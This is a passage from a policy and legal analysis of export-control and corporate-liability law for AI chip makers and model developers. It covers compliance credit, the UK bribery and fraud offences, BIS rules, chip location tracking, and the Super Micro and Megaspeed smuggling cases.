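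Sales far above local demand can also identify a reseller, as Tate's orders did. Suppose a country's data centers can run 5,000 advanced servers, and its ten resellers together order 20,000. The manufacturer knows that most of the servers cannot be running there, but not who is responsible. If one reseller ordered 15,000, at least 10,000 of its servers must be in storage or abroad. The reseller may have a lawful explanation, such as a data center under construction or a licensed sale to a neighboring country, but the manufacturer now has a reason to ask for it.

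Repeated incidents can also be strong evidence that a reseller is a smuggler. Of the 200 resellers in the earlier example, about four are smugglers. Suppose that in any year investigators trace a diverted shipment to 50% of the smugglers and to 5% of the honest resellers, whose customers deceived them. Each year with an incident then multiplies the odds that a reseller is a smuggler by ten. The chance rises from 2% to 17% after one such year, 67% after two and 95% after three.

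These invented figures assume that the incidents are independent. If one dishonest customer deceived the reseller three times, the incidents would be stronger evidence that the reseller was careless than that it was a smuggler. A reseller with a million users will also have more fraudsters among them than one with a thousand, so a model developer should compare the rate of abuse across resellers and not just the number of reports.

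Even a seller with specific knowledge is not necessarily an accomplice under *Direct Sales*. The case against it becomes much stronger if the seller also offers the reseller special discounts, advises it to split up its orders or helps it pass an inspection. Taiwanese prosecutors accuse the Nvidia manager in the Keelung case of something like helping a reseller pass an inspection.

The outcome is less clear for a model developer that learns an account belongs to a scammer and leaves it open. The developer could cite *Twitter* and argue that it merely failed to close an account. But its model writes the scam emails on request, whereas a social media company hosts what its users write. A court could reasonably treat that as active help, particularly if the developer had already confirmed what the account was for.

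A developer that releases open weights can't cut off a user who misuses the model by closing an account. A claim against the developer would therefore probably have to focus on its decision to release the model, when it knew only that some people would misuse it.

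## Credit for compliance programs and the defence of adequate procedures

A company can vet its distributors carefully and still find that one of them, or one of its own salespeople, has paid a bribe. In the United States, the company can still be guilty, but the authorities may give it compliance credit, meaning a lighter charge, fine or outcome, because it ran a genuine program to prevent violations. In the United Kingdom, the company is not guilty if it proves that it had adequate procedures.

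### What counts as an effective program

The most influential American definition comes from the Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes guidelines for federal judges. It adopted its chapter on companies in 1991. Under the current version, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a company must:

- set standards and procedures for preventing and detecting crime;
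- have its board oversee the program, make a senior executive responsible for it, and give the staff who run it enough resources and direct access to the board;
- try to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority;
- train its staff and, where appropriate, its agents;
- monitor and audit its operations, evaluate the program, and let people report suspicions without fear of retaliation;
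- reward compliance, and discipline people who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent them; and
- respond to any crime it discovers and try to prevent another.

The company must also periodically assess its risks and adapt the program to them. A server maker would therefore be expected to check unfamiliar resellers more closely than a well-known cloud company. The commission adds that large companies should, where appropriate, encourage the smaller firms they deal with to adopt their own programs. A company that ignores industry practice or government standards is less likely to get credit, so a chip seller that skipped the checks BIS recommends would have a weaker claim to it.

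Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors ask whether a company's compliance program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice (Grilli, Maass and Ray, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, 2022).

Suppose a server maker requires a site visit before every large order. The rule is well designed if the visitor has to compare the building's power supply with the number of servers. The company isn't applying it in good faith if the visitor reports to a sales director whose bonus depends on the order. The rule probably isn't working if every site has passed for three years while servers keep turning up in China.

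### How a program changes the fine

To calculate a company's fine, judges start with a base fine, which is usually the largest of three amounts: the company's gain from the crime, the loss it caused at least recklessly, and a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offence. They then multiply it by a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which depend on the company's culpability score, to get the range for the fine.

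Every company starts with 5 points. It gains points if, for example, senior staff took part in the crime or the company obstructed the investigation. It loses 3 points if it had an effective compliance program, and up to 5 for promptly reporting the crime, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility.

Take a company with 300 employees and a base fine of $100 million. One of its directors approved a bribe, which adds 3 points and brings the score to 8.

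| Credit | Score | Multiplier | Fine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | $160 million to $320 million |
| Effective program only | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $100 million to $200 million |
| Reporting, cooperation and acceptance only | 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $60 million to $120 million |
| Both | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $5 million to $20 million |

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) raised the dollar amounts in the table of offences but did not change the scores or multipliers, so the calculation still holds.

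This company would have trouble getting the fine in the second row, because a director took part in the crime. It can therefore get program credit only if it meets four conditions. The program must have detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly. The person running the program must report directly to the board, and nobody running it can have joined in the crime or ignored it. A company that meets these conditions has already done much of what it needs to earn the other 5 points. If a sales manager had approved the bribe instead, the judge would presume the program was ineffective, but the company could try to prove otherwise.

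The judge also adds to the fine any profit from the crime that the company has not paid back, so a company fined $5 million still cannot keep the proceeds of a bribe.

The formula covers bribery, but Grilli and colleagues note that it does not cover export offences. A judge sentencing a chip seller for illegal exports sets the fine under general sentencing law, with no fixed discount for a compliance program. The judge must still put the company on probation if it has at least 50 employees and no effective program, and can order it to create one.

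### How often companies receive program credit

US federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 received the sentencing reduction for an effective compliance program. None of the 11 had reported its crime, so none qualified for the largest possible reduction.

Credit was rare partly because almost 90% of the organizations had no program and judges applied the fine formula to only 2,421 organizations. But 398 did have some kind of program, and the 11 that received credit amount to less than 3% of that number. Credit remained rare in fiscal year 2025, when one of the 36 organizations sentenced under the formula received it for a program and none received it for self-reporting, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission.

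These figures probably understate the value of a compliance program. About 70% of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and a small firm whose owner committed the crime is unlikely to have had a good program. The data also omit companies that prosecutors decline to charge or that complete a deferred prosecution agreement, because those companies are never sentenced. If good programs mainly help companies avoid conviction, most sentenced companies will have bad ones. The data cannot show how often programs have that effect.

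### The Justice Department's self-disclosure policy

On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide self-disclosure policy, with an exception for antitrust. It replaced the policies of individual divisions and US attorneys' offices, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The division that prosecutes export crimes previously had its own policy, but a company that discloses that its staff helped to smuggle chips can now expect broadly the same terms as one that discloses a bribe.

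The best outcome for the company is that prosecutors decline to charge it. To get this, the company must come forward voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem promptly, and there must be no serious aggravating facts, such as a recent conviction for a similar offence. It must still give up its profits from the crime.

Some companies cooperate and fix the problem but miss the first tier, perhaps because they reported too late for the disclosure to count as voluntary. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* describes the terms for these "near miss" cases. Unless the facts are particularly egregious, the company gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years and a penalty reduction of 50% to 75%, and it does not have to pay for an outside monitor. In all other cases prosecutors have more discretion. The reduction in these cases is at most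 50% under the Criminal Division's May 2025 policy, which the new policy largely extends, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement*.

A compliance program can help a company earn these outcomes, but it is not enough by itself for any of them. It helps the company find crimes so that it can report them, and prosecutors consider improvements to the program when they decide whether the company has fixed the problem.

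### How BIS sets a civil penalty

BIS can penalize an exporter that did not know it was breaking the rules, and a good compliance program is not a defence. It can affect the amount. Under the penalty guidelines in Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of the EAR, which BIS revised in September 2024, officials start with a base penalty that depends on two things: whether the violation was egregious and whether the company disclosed it. For an illegal export of servers worth $50 million, the maximum base penalties would be:

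| | Company disclosed it | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not egregious | $25 million | $50 million |
| Egregious | $50 million | $100 million |

The bottom right figure is twice the value of the servers, which is the legal maximum for a transaction of this size. The $252 million penalty against Applied Materials was also twice the value of the equipment it shipped.

BIS then adjusts the amount based partly on the compliance program the company had at the time, including whether the program uncovered the problem. A poor program can count against the company. The penalty can also be reduced if the company corrected the cause of the violation, cooperated exceptionally well, or would probably have received a license had it applied. That last factor will rarely help a seller whose servers went to a buyer that BIS wanted to exclude. Deliberately concealing a significant violation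 increases the penalty.

In a 2023 memo, BIS's enforcement chief also offered credit to companies that report violations by others. A chip maker that reports a reseller's smuggling can therefore earn credit even if it did nothing wrong itself, and can use that credit if BIS later brings a case against it.

### Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, makes a company guilty if an associated person pays a bribe to win business or a business advantage for it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone in management knew about the bribe, or prosecute the briber first. The offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK, according to the official notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* (2010).

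An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf. This normally includes employees and agents, but distributors are harder to classify. A reseller that just buys servers and sells them on is probably not performing a service for the manufacturer, but a distributor that also negotiates with customers for the manufacturer, or runs its local marketing, may well be. Prosecutors would also have to show that the distributor meant to win business for the manufacturer, not only for itself.

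The company has a defence if it proves on the balance of probabilities (that is, more likely than not) that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribes. The Act does not define "adequate", but the Ministry of Justice published guidance in 2011 based on six principles: procedures in proportion to the risk, commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, due diligence, communication and training, and regular review. The ministry accepted that no procedures can prevent every bribe. A company needs the defence only after someone has paid a bribe, so requiring procedures to prevent every bribe would make the defence useless.

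Compared with the American approach, section 7 makes it easier to convict a company that did nothing to prevent bribery, but gives more protection to one that did a lot. A jury, not a prosecutor, has the final say on whether the procedures were good enough. The defence is all or nothing, so a company with a nearly adequate program is as guilty as one with no program, although the judge can consider the difference when setting the fine.

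### R v Skansen

Skansen Interiors was the first company to contest a section 7 charge, and it lost. It refurbished offices in and around London. Its staff of about 30 worked in one open-plan room, according to CMS's *The jury is out on compliance in the first test*. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6 million in total after one of its directors bribed a project manager who was helping to run the tender. Skansen paid the manager £10,000 and promised another £29,000.

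A new chief executive learned of the payments in early 2014. He started an investigation, introduced an anti-bribery policy, dismissed the managing director and reported the bribes to the authorities, according to Travers Smith's *Bribery Update*. The individuals involved pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged the company, although it had stopped trading. Mondaq reports that they wanted to "send a message" to other businesses about compliance.

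Skansen argued that a small firm working in one city did not need elaborate procedures. It had ordinary financial controls, but no specific anti-corruption policy when the director paid the bribe, according to DAC Beachcroft. The policy it adopted afterwards could not help, because the defence depends on what a company had in place at the time. The jury found it guilty in 2018. The company had no assets to pay a fine, so the judge imposed no punishment.

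Lawyers disagree about how much the Skansen case proves. DAC Beachcroft concludes that accounting rules and general policies are not enough on their own. Barry and Richard's *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot* (2018) doubts that the case is much of a precedent. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows whether a short written policy would have been enough to acquit Skansen. Clifford Chance's *First Contested Prosecution for Failure to Prevent Bribery* (2018) likewise found that the case left most questions about the defence unanswered.

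The decision to prosecute may also have been counterproductive. A manager who reads about Skansen learns that a company can investigate, dismiss the people responsible, report itself and still be convicted. Under the current American policy, a company that did the same would have a good chance of avoiding charges.

### Failure to prevent fraud

The UK extended this approach to fraud on September 1, 2025. A large organization is now guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a listed fraud offence for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Here too, prosecutors need not show that managers ordered or knew of the fraud, according to the UK government's *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA*.

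An organization is large if it meets two of three tests: turnover of more than £36 million, assets of more than £18 million, or more than 250 employees. The fine has no upper limit, as Staffordshire PFCC's *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (2025) notes. A firm the size of Skansen would be exempt.

The defence differs slightly from the one for bribery. According to the government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud*, the company must prove, again on the balance of probabilities, either that its procedures were reasonable or that it was reasonable to have none. The Fraud Advisory Panel's *Failure to prevent fraud offence* notes that this guidance follows the same six principles as the bribery guidance.

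The offence could apply to some chip smuggling. A reseller's employee who lies to a server maker about the end user to earn money for the reseller may be committing fraud. The reseller would then need to show that it had reasonable procedures. The server maker would usually be the victim of the lie, so the offence would do little to make it check its customers. Parliament would have to create a separate failure-to-prevent offence to cover makers of chips or models.

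### Why a company might be better off not looking

Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman gave the standard economic argument for compliance credit in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They pointed out that when a company is liable for its employees' crimes, monitoring saves it money by preventing some crimes but also exposes others that the government would have missed.

Suppose a company's employees and agents commit 20 violations a year. The government detects 10% of them and fines the company $10 million for each, so the company can expect to pay $20 million. If the company monitors its staff, the number of violations falls to 10, but investigators learn of 40% of them because the company's audits and interviews produce evidence. The company can then expect to pay $40 million, twice as much as before, even though it has halved its violations.

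Suppose also that monitoring costs $4 million a year. The company is then better off monitoring only if the fine in each case falls by more than 60%, to below $4 million.

| | Violations | Cases | Fine per case | Total fines | Cost of program | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitoring | 20 | 2 | $10 million | $20 million | None | $20 million |
| Monitoring, no credit | 10 | 4 | $10 million | $40 million | $4 million | $44 million |
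| Monitoring, 70% credit | 10 | 4 | $3 million | $12 million | $4 million | $16 million |

With these invented numbers, the 3 points for an effective program would not be enough, because reducing the score from 8 to 5 cuts the fine by only 37.5% and leaves a total cost of $29 million. A 75% reduction from the Justice Department would be enough, but a 50% reduction would not.

A company that expects to pay lower fines has less reason to prevent crime in other ways, such as by leaving a corrupt market. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favored a high standard penalty with a large discount for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. If the standard fine in the example were $30 million, a company without monitoring would expect to pay $60 million. Monitoring would then be worthwhile even if the discounted fine were $10 million.

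A server maker faces this problem if it considers checking serial numbers at customers' data centers months after a sale. The checks would deter some smugglers, but they would also create records of missing servers, and those records could show that the company knew which reseller to suspect. BIS's warning against self-blinding discourages the company from avoiding this information, while credit for its compliance program gives it a positive reason to collect it.

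### Cosmetic compliance

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made the best-known case against this kind of credit in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She argued that courts and regulators cannot easily distinguish a program that prevents crime from one that only appears to. A company can cheaply buy a code of conduct, an online course and a telephone hotline, and claim the credit without changing how it does business. She found little evidence that such programs reduced misconduct. She also noted that lawyers and compliance consultants profit from demand for these programs and help shape what authorities consider good practice.

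In the earlier example, the company could be tempted to adopt a paper program. Suppose the program costs $1 million and prevents no violations, so there are still 20 violations and two cases. If prosecutors mistake it for a real program and reduce each fine to $3 million, the company pays $7 million in total, less than half the $16 million cost of real monitoring. The real program would be cheaper only if prosecutors recognized the fake about two-thirds of the time and charged the full fine when they did.

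Oracle's 70% discount in India suggests that a compliance policy can look sensible on paper but fail in practice. Someone outside the local sales team had to approve large discounts, but the approver asked for no evidence to justify this one. A prosecutor who read only the written policy would not have known that.

American authorities have partly answered Krawiec's criticism. Judges rarely give credit for compliance programs, and prosecutors are supposed to ask whether a program works in practice. The largest reductions also depend on reporting a crime, and a company with a paper program will seldom have found one to report. The UK defence is more exposed to the criticism because a company can use it without having reported anything. If a jury accepts a paper program as adequate, the company pays no fine for the offence.

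## What US export law requires of AI chip makers

A chip maker that exports without a required license can be penalized even if it was careful. In other situations, including most that involve a reseller, its liability depends partly on what it knew.

### What BIS and prosecutors must prove

Whether a chip needs a license usually depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. To impose a civil penalty, BIS need only show that the company exported the chip without a required license. A federal appeals court accepted this standard in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

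Many rules about how a buyer will use a product apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of that use, which includes being aware that it is highly probable. To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

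| What the server maker does | Civil penalty? | Crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Ships restricted servers to China without a license because a clerk misread the order | Yes | No |
| Ships to a buyer with a forbidden use, but has no sign of that use | No | No |
| Ships knowing of the use, but not that the law forbids it | Yes | Probably not |
| Ships knowing both | Yes | Yes |

### When a reseller diverts the servers

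Suppose a server maker sells 100 restricted servers to a reseller in California, and the reseller smuggles them to China. The server maker delivered them within the United States, so it exported nothing and needed no license. The reseller is the exporter, so only the reseller is strictly liable.

The server maker can still be liable under General Prohibition Ten, which bars anyone from selling, financing or servicing controlled goods with knowledge that an export violation has happened or is about to happen. The rule covers sales inside the United States, so the company could face a penalty for a domestic sale if its sales director thought the reseller was very probably a smuggler. If the company later learns that the servers are in China and repairs them anyway, the repair may be a new violation. Nvidia says it gives diverted products no support or updates, according to The Decoder's *Two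 face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*.

The server maker's liability is less clear if the reseller is in a foreign country where the sale needs no license. If the reseller uses the servers for a year and then sells them to a Chinese company, the second sale is the reseller's own violation. But the export regulations treat a shipment that only passes through a country as an export to its final destination. If the reseller always meant to forward the servers to China, BIS could argue that the server maker exported them there without a license, even though the reseller had deceived the maker.

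A chip sale to a permitted country can still need a license if the buyer has a Chinese parent company. This requirement dates from November 2023 and also covers buyers with parents in other countries under a US arms embargo, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS did not suspend the requirement in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing. Exporters had been unsure about this, but the law firm alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement stayed in force because it was older than the rule.

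### Licenses for five more countries, and for China

BIS's interim final rule of November 19, 2026 made the largest recent change to these duties. It took effect immediately, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement (2026). The Commerce Department was under pressure at the time over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

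The new license requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the commerce secretary can extend it to other countries. Before November, a server maker shipping to a Malaysian reseller needed no license unless the buyer had a parent in an embargoed country or the servers were actually bound for a restricted country, so its liability depended largely on what it knew about diversion. Now it breaks the rules if it ships without a license, even if the servers never leave Malaysia.

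The exclusion for companies with US headquarters covers final recipients as well as end users, according to Morrison Foerster. It requires monthly reports, as Stan notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The exclusion is only as reliable as the seller's information about the recipient's identity and ownership.

Some sales to China are lawful with a license. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications for certain older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Among other conditions, sellers must screen their customers, arrange independent testing in the United States and certify that the sale will not leave American buyers short. A seller that breaks a license condition violates export law even if nobody diverts the chips, so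 a license can make due diligence a legal duty rather than just evidence of good faith.

### Data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies

A Chinese company has less need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The interim final rule limits such rentals by controlling the chips that go into the data center.

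An exporter now needs a license to send the chips to any country if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS decides these applications case by case. The rule exempts recommender systems like those that online shops and social media companies use.

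The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them, or 42 servers, would reach the threshold. An order the size of the Keelung one, which was for 130 servers, would be at least three times the threshold if each server held eight B200s.

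The rule counts linked data centers together, so a cloud company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its Chinese customers between buildings that work as one system. Installing the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them either. Morrison Foerster notes that the exemption export rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content is unavailable here.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a server maker supplies a data center in Japan that has only Japanese customers. A year later, the operator rents enough of the servers to a Chinese AI developer to pass the threshold. The server maker has not violated this control, because the control depends on what it knew at the time of the sale. The owner or operator needs the license, even if it bought the servers secondhand. But if the server maker hears about the Chinese customer and then sells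 the operator another 100 servers, it needs a license for the new sale.

Data centers that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements are open to challenge. Congress could strengthen BIS's legal position by giving it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do that by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

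### Foundries and model weights

Nvidia designs chips but pays foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to manufacture them. A Chinese chip designer could set up a shell company in Singapore and use it to order a powerful AI chip from a foundry, describing the chip as something less sensitive. The foundry might never learn who was behind the order.

Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. One way to do so is to have an approved packaging company, which assembles finished chips, confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The manufacturer can also show that BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer.

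The November 2026 rule leaves manufacturers with fewer ways to rebut the presumption that a chip is restricted. The restrictions depend on where an unapproved designer or its ultimate parent is based, and they apply to countries for which advanced chips need a license. The presumption puts a foundry in a weaker position than a server maker under an ordinary end-use rule, because the foundry must have evidence that the chip is not restricted, and BIS does not have to prove that the foundry suspected anything.

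The same rule removed the export category for AI model weights. That category would have covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS never enforced it. A developer still has to consider sanctions and rules on military uses, but it does not need an export license just because its model is powerful.

### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also write to a company to require a license for a particular customer, product or use. These notices are called "is informed" letters because the regulations require a license once BIS has informed a company of an unacceptable risk of misuse or diversion. BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

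A company that receives such a letter can no longer rely on its own view of the customer. If BIS tells a server maker that it needs a license to supply a certain reseller, the server maker still needs the license even if an inspector later visits the reseller and finds nothing wrong. By contrast, it could have resolved an ordinary red flag through its own investigation. The regulations also state that the lack of a notice does not excuse a violation.

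The government has also used these letters to restrict sales to a whole country. In August 2022 it required Nvidia to get a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, several weeks before BIS published general rules on advanced chips. In April 2025 it did the same for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell.

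Letters are faster to issue than regulations, but each one binds only the company that receives it, so a suspect reseller can order from another supplier that hasn't received one. If BIS has good evidence against a reseller, it would do better to write to every likely supplier or to add the reseller to its Entity List, the public list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods.

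### Three penalties

In November 2024 the American foundry GlobalFoundries agreed to pay $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries made 74 shipments without a license and blamed a data-entry error. BIS did not need to show that anyone at the company knew the shipments were illegal. GlobalFoundries had reported the violations itself and cooperated, and it paid about 3% of the value of the goods, compared with 200% for Applied Materials.

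Cadence, the chip design software company, paid far more in July 2025 for supplying a Chinese military university through a customer with a different name. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015. That year, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the other name in English because the subject was "too sensitive". Staff in China hid the real customer from the company's export compliance team. Searching the Entity List for the name on the order would not have exposed the university, but checking who was using the software, and where, might have.

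Cadence agreed to a $95 million civil penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. It received some credit for cooperating but none for voluntary disclosure, because it had not reported the violations itself. Disclosure does not explain the whole difference between this penalty and the one for GlobalFoundries, because GlobalFoundries made a mistake and reported it, whereas some Cadence employees knew who the customer was and concealed it.

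US export regulations still apply to controlled goods after they arrive in another country, so a company's foreign subsidiaries have to screen local customers too. In January 2026 a European company settled with BIS for $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary sold chipmaking items to a foundry on the Entity List, according to Morrison Foerster. The sale took place within China, so border checks alone would have missed it.

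All three companies paid penalties for their own conduct or that of their subsidiaries. None of the cases shows how BIS would treat a chip maker whose independent reseller had deceived it.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip maker could learn about diversion much sooner if its chips reported their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would be a step toward such reporting. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had diverted the chip.

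The mechanism need not be electronic. The options include data center inspections, written statements from companies and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare.

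A chip's location is harder to fake when a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Otherwise the smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for it.

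In August 2025, Nvidia publicly objected to tracking features and remote "kill switches". Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that attackers could exploit them, which would be especially dangerous in hospitals and aircraft. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan to give the government access to encrypted communications, which failed after researchers found security flaws. The Decoder reports that he also rejected comparisons with phone-finding apps, because phone owners can choose whether to use them.

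These arguments are stronger against kill switches than against location checks. An attacker who took over a kill switch could shut down a hospital's computers. An attacker who took over a location check might learn only where the computers were, though that could still matter to a military or intelligence customer. Making location checks optional would satisfy Nvidia's concern about user control, but smugglers would turn them off.

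The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, according to Newsroom America.

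The Chip Security Act may soon pass as part of the annual defense bill. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip measures in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The main one would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since it was one of three chip bills under consideration in November. But Congress had not released the final text by December 4, and chip makers did not yet have to track their products.

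If the bill becomes law, location signals could also change what a chip maker knows. A signal showing that a chip is in China is strong evidence of diversion. A chip that stops sending signals may be broken, in storage or on a network its owner has disconnected from the internet. But if 60 of the 100 servers sold to one reseller stopped sending signals in the same week, the chip maker would have a specific reason to question that reseller before selling it more.

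## The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases tested against the standard

Two large American investigations concern whether Nvidia servers were where their buyers said they were. In one, prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Super Micro over servers worth about $2.5 billion. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that acquired more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported no known charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of November 11, 2026.

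### Dummy servers and swapped serial numbers

The Super Micro indictment, made public in March 2026, charges three people linked to the company, including its co-founder. Prosecutors allege that restricted servers went to China while dummy servers took their place. They allege that 2,107 servers counted in August 2025 were dummies, and that people in the scheme swapped serial numbers, which would let a dummy pass for a server that had already left.

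A broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, and the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The guilty plea establishes only the broker's guilt, so prosecutors must still prove their case against the co-founder.

If the allegations are true, the co-founder knew about the smuggling, and prosecutors don't need the doctrine of willful blindness to convict him. The doctrine matters more for people who relied on the server count. An employee who read that 2,107 servers were in place, with the right serial numbers, had some reason to think the buyer was honest. Smugglers probably wouldn't use dummy servers unless they expected an inspection, so the alleged use of dummies is also evidence that somebody was checking.

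But the check was weak if it consisted of counting boxes and reading labels. If every server was a dummy, an inspector could have found out by switching one on. Even if only one in ten had been a dummy, testing 30 at random would have found at least one about 96% of the time. Before the indictment, a company could perhaps have argued that counting the servers and matching their serial numbers was reasonable care. That argument is much harder to make now that smugglers' alleged methods are public. Asia Times (2026) reported proposals to require license applicants to give binding end-user commitments that independent auditors could check, but an auditor who reads only the labels could be fooled in the same way.

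Super Micro faces more legal risk than a seller deceived by a stranger, because a company can be liable for crimes that employees commit partly for its benefit, and a seller normally benefits from $2.5 billion in sales. Prosecutors have so far charged only individuals, and it is unclear whether they consider the company's controls adequate. To hold Nvidia liable for selling the chips, BIS would have to show that Nvidia itself was aware of a high probability that these servers would go to China. Proof that a Super Micro insider knew would not be enough.

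### Taiwan and EarthMade

The Taiwanese indictment of August 2026 also involves an alleged failure of inspection. If the Nvidia manager assured his superiors that Chief Telecom's site had passed, they had asked the right question and received a false answer. Because he also worked with the people making the sale, his superiors could still have asked for photographs or the data center's own statement about its power supply.

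The EarthMade case tests the standard on a supplier with no alleged insider. US authorities arrested the owner of a small California reseller in October 2026, and prosecutors allege, but have not proved, that he sent 27 restricted servers, costing roughly $281,000 each, to Kuala Lumpur. BIS did not yet require a license for most shipments to Malaysia, so the supplier's liability would depend on what it knew. The order's size and overseas destination would have given the supplier reason to ask who the end user was. If it asked and received a plausible, documented answer, a later diversion would not show that it had known the servers would be diverted.

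### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed was part of 7Road, a gaming company in China that has state-backed investors, until the two separated in 2023. Megaspeed had soon bought Nvidia chips worth $2 billion, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a news investigation. Most came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned for aiding China's military. The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia.

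Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) puts the total at more than $4.8 billion over two years. According to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that sales came to "a few billion dollars".

Megaspeed's Chinese origin and very large orders do not prove diversion. Until November 2026, a company could generally keep chips in Malaysia and rent their computing power to Chinese customers without breaking export law. But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent were based in China, exporters would have needed a license to supply it with chips in any country, and would be strictly liable for shipping without one. Who controlled Megaspeed therefore mattered as much as where it kept its servers.

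### Who knew what, and when

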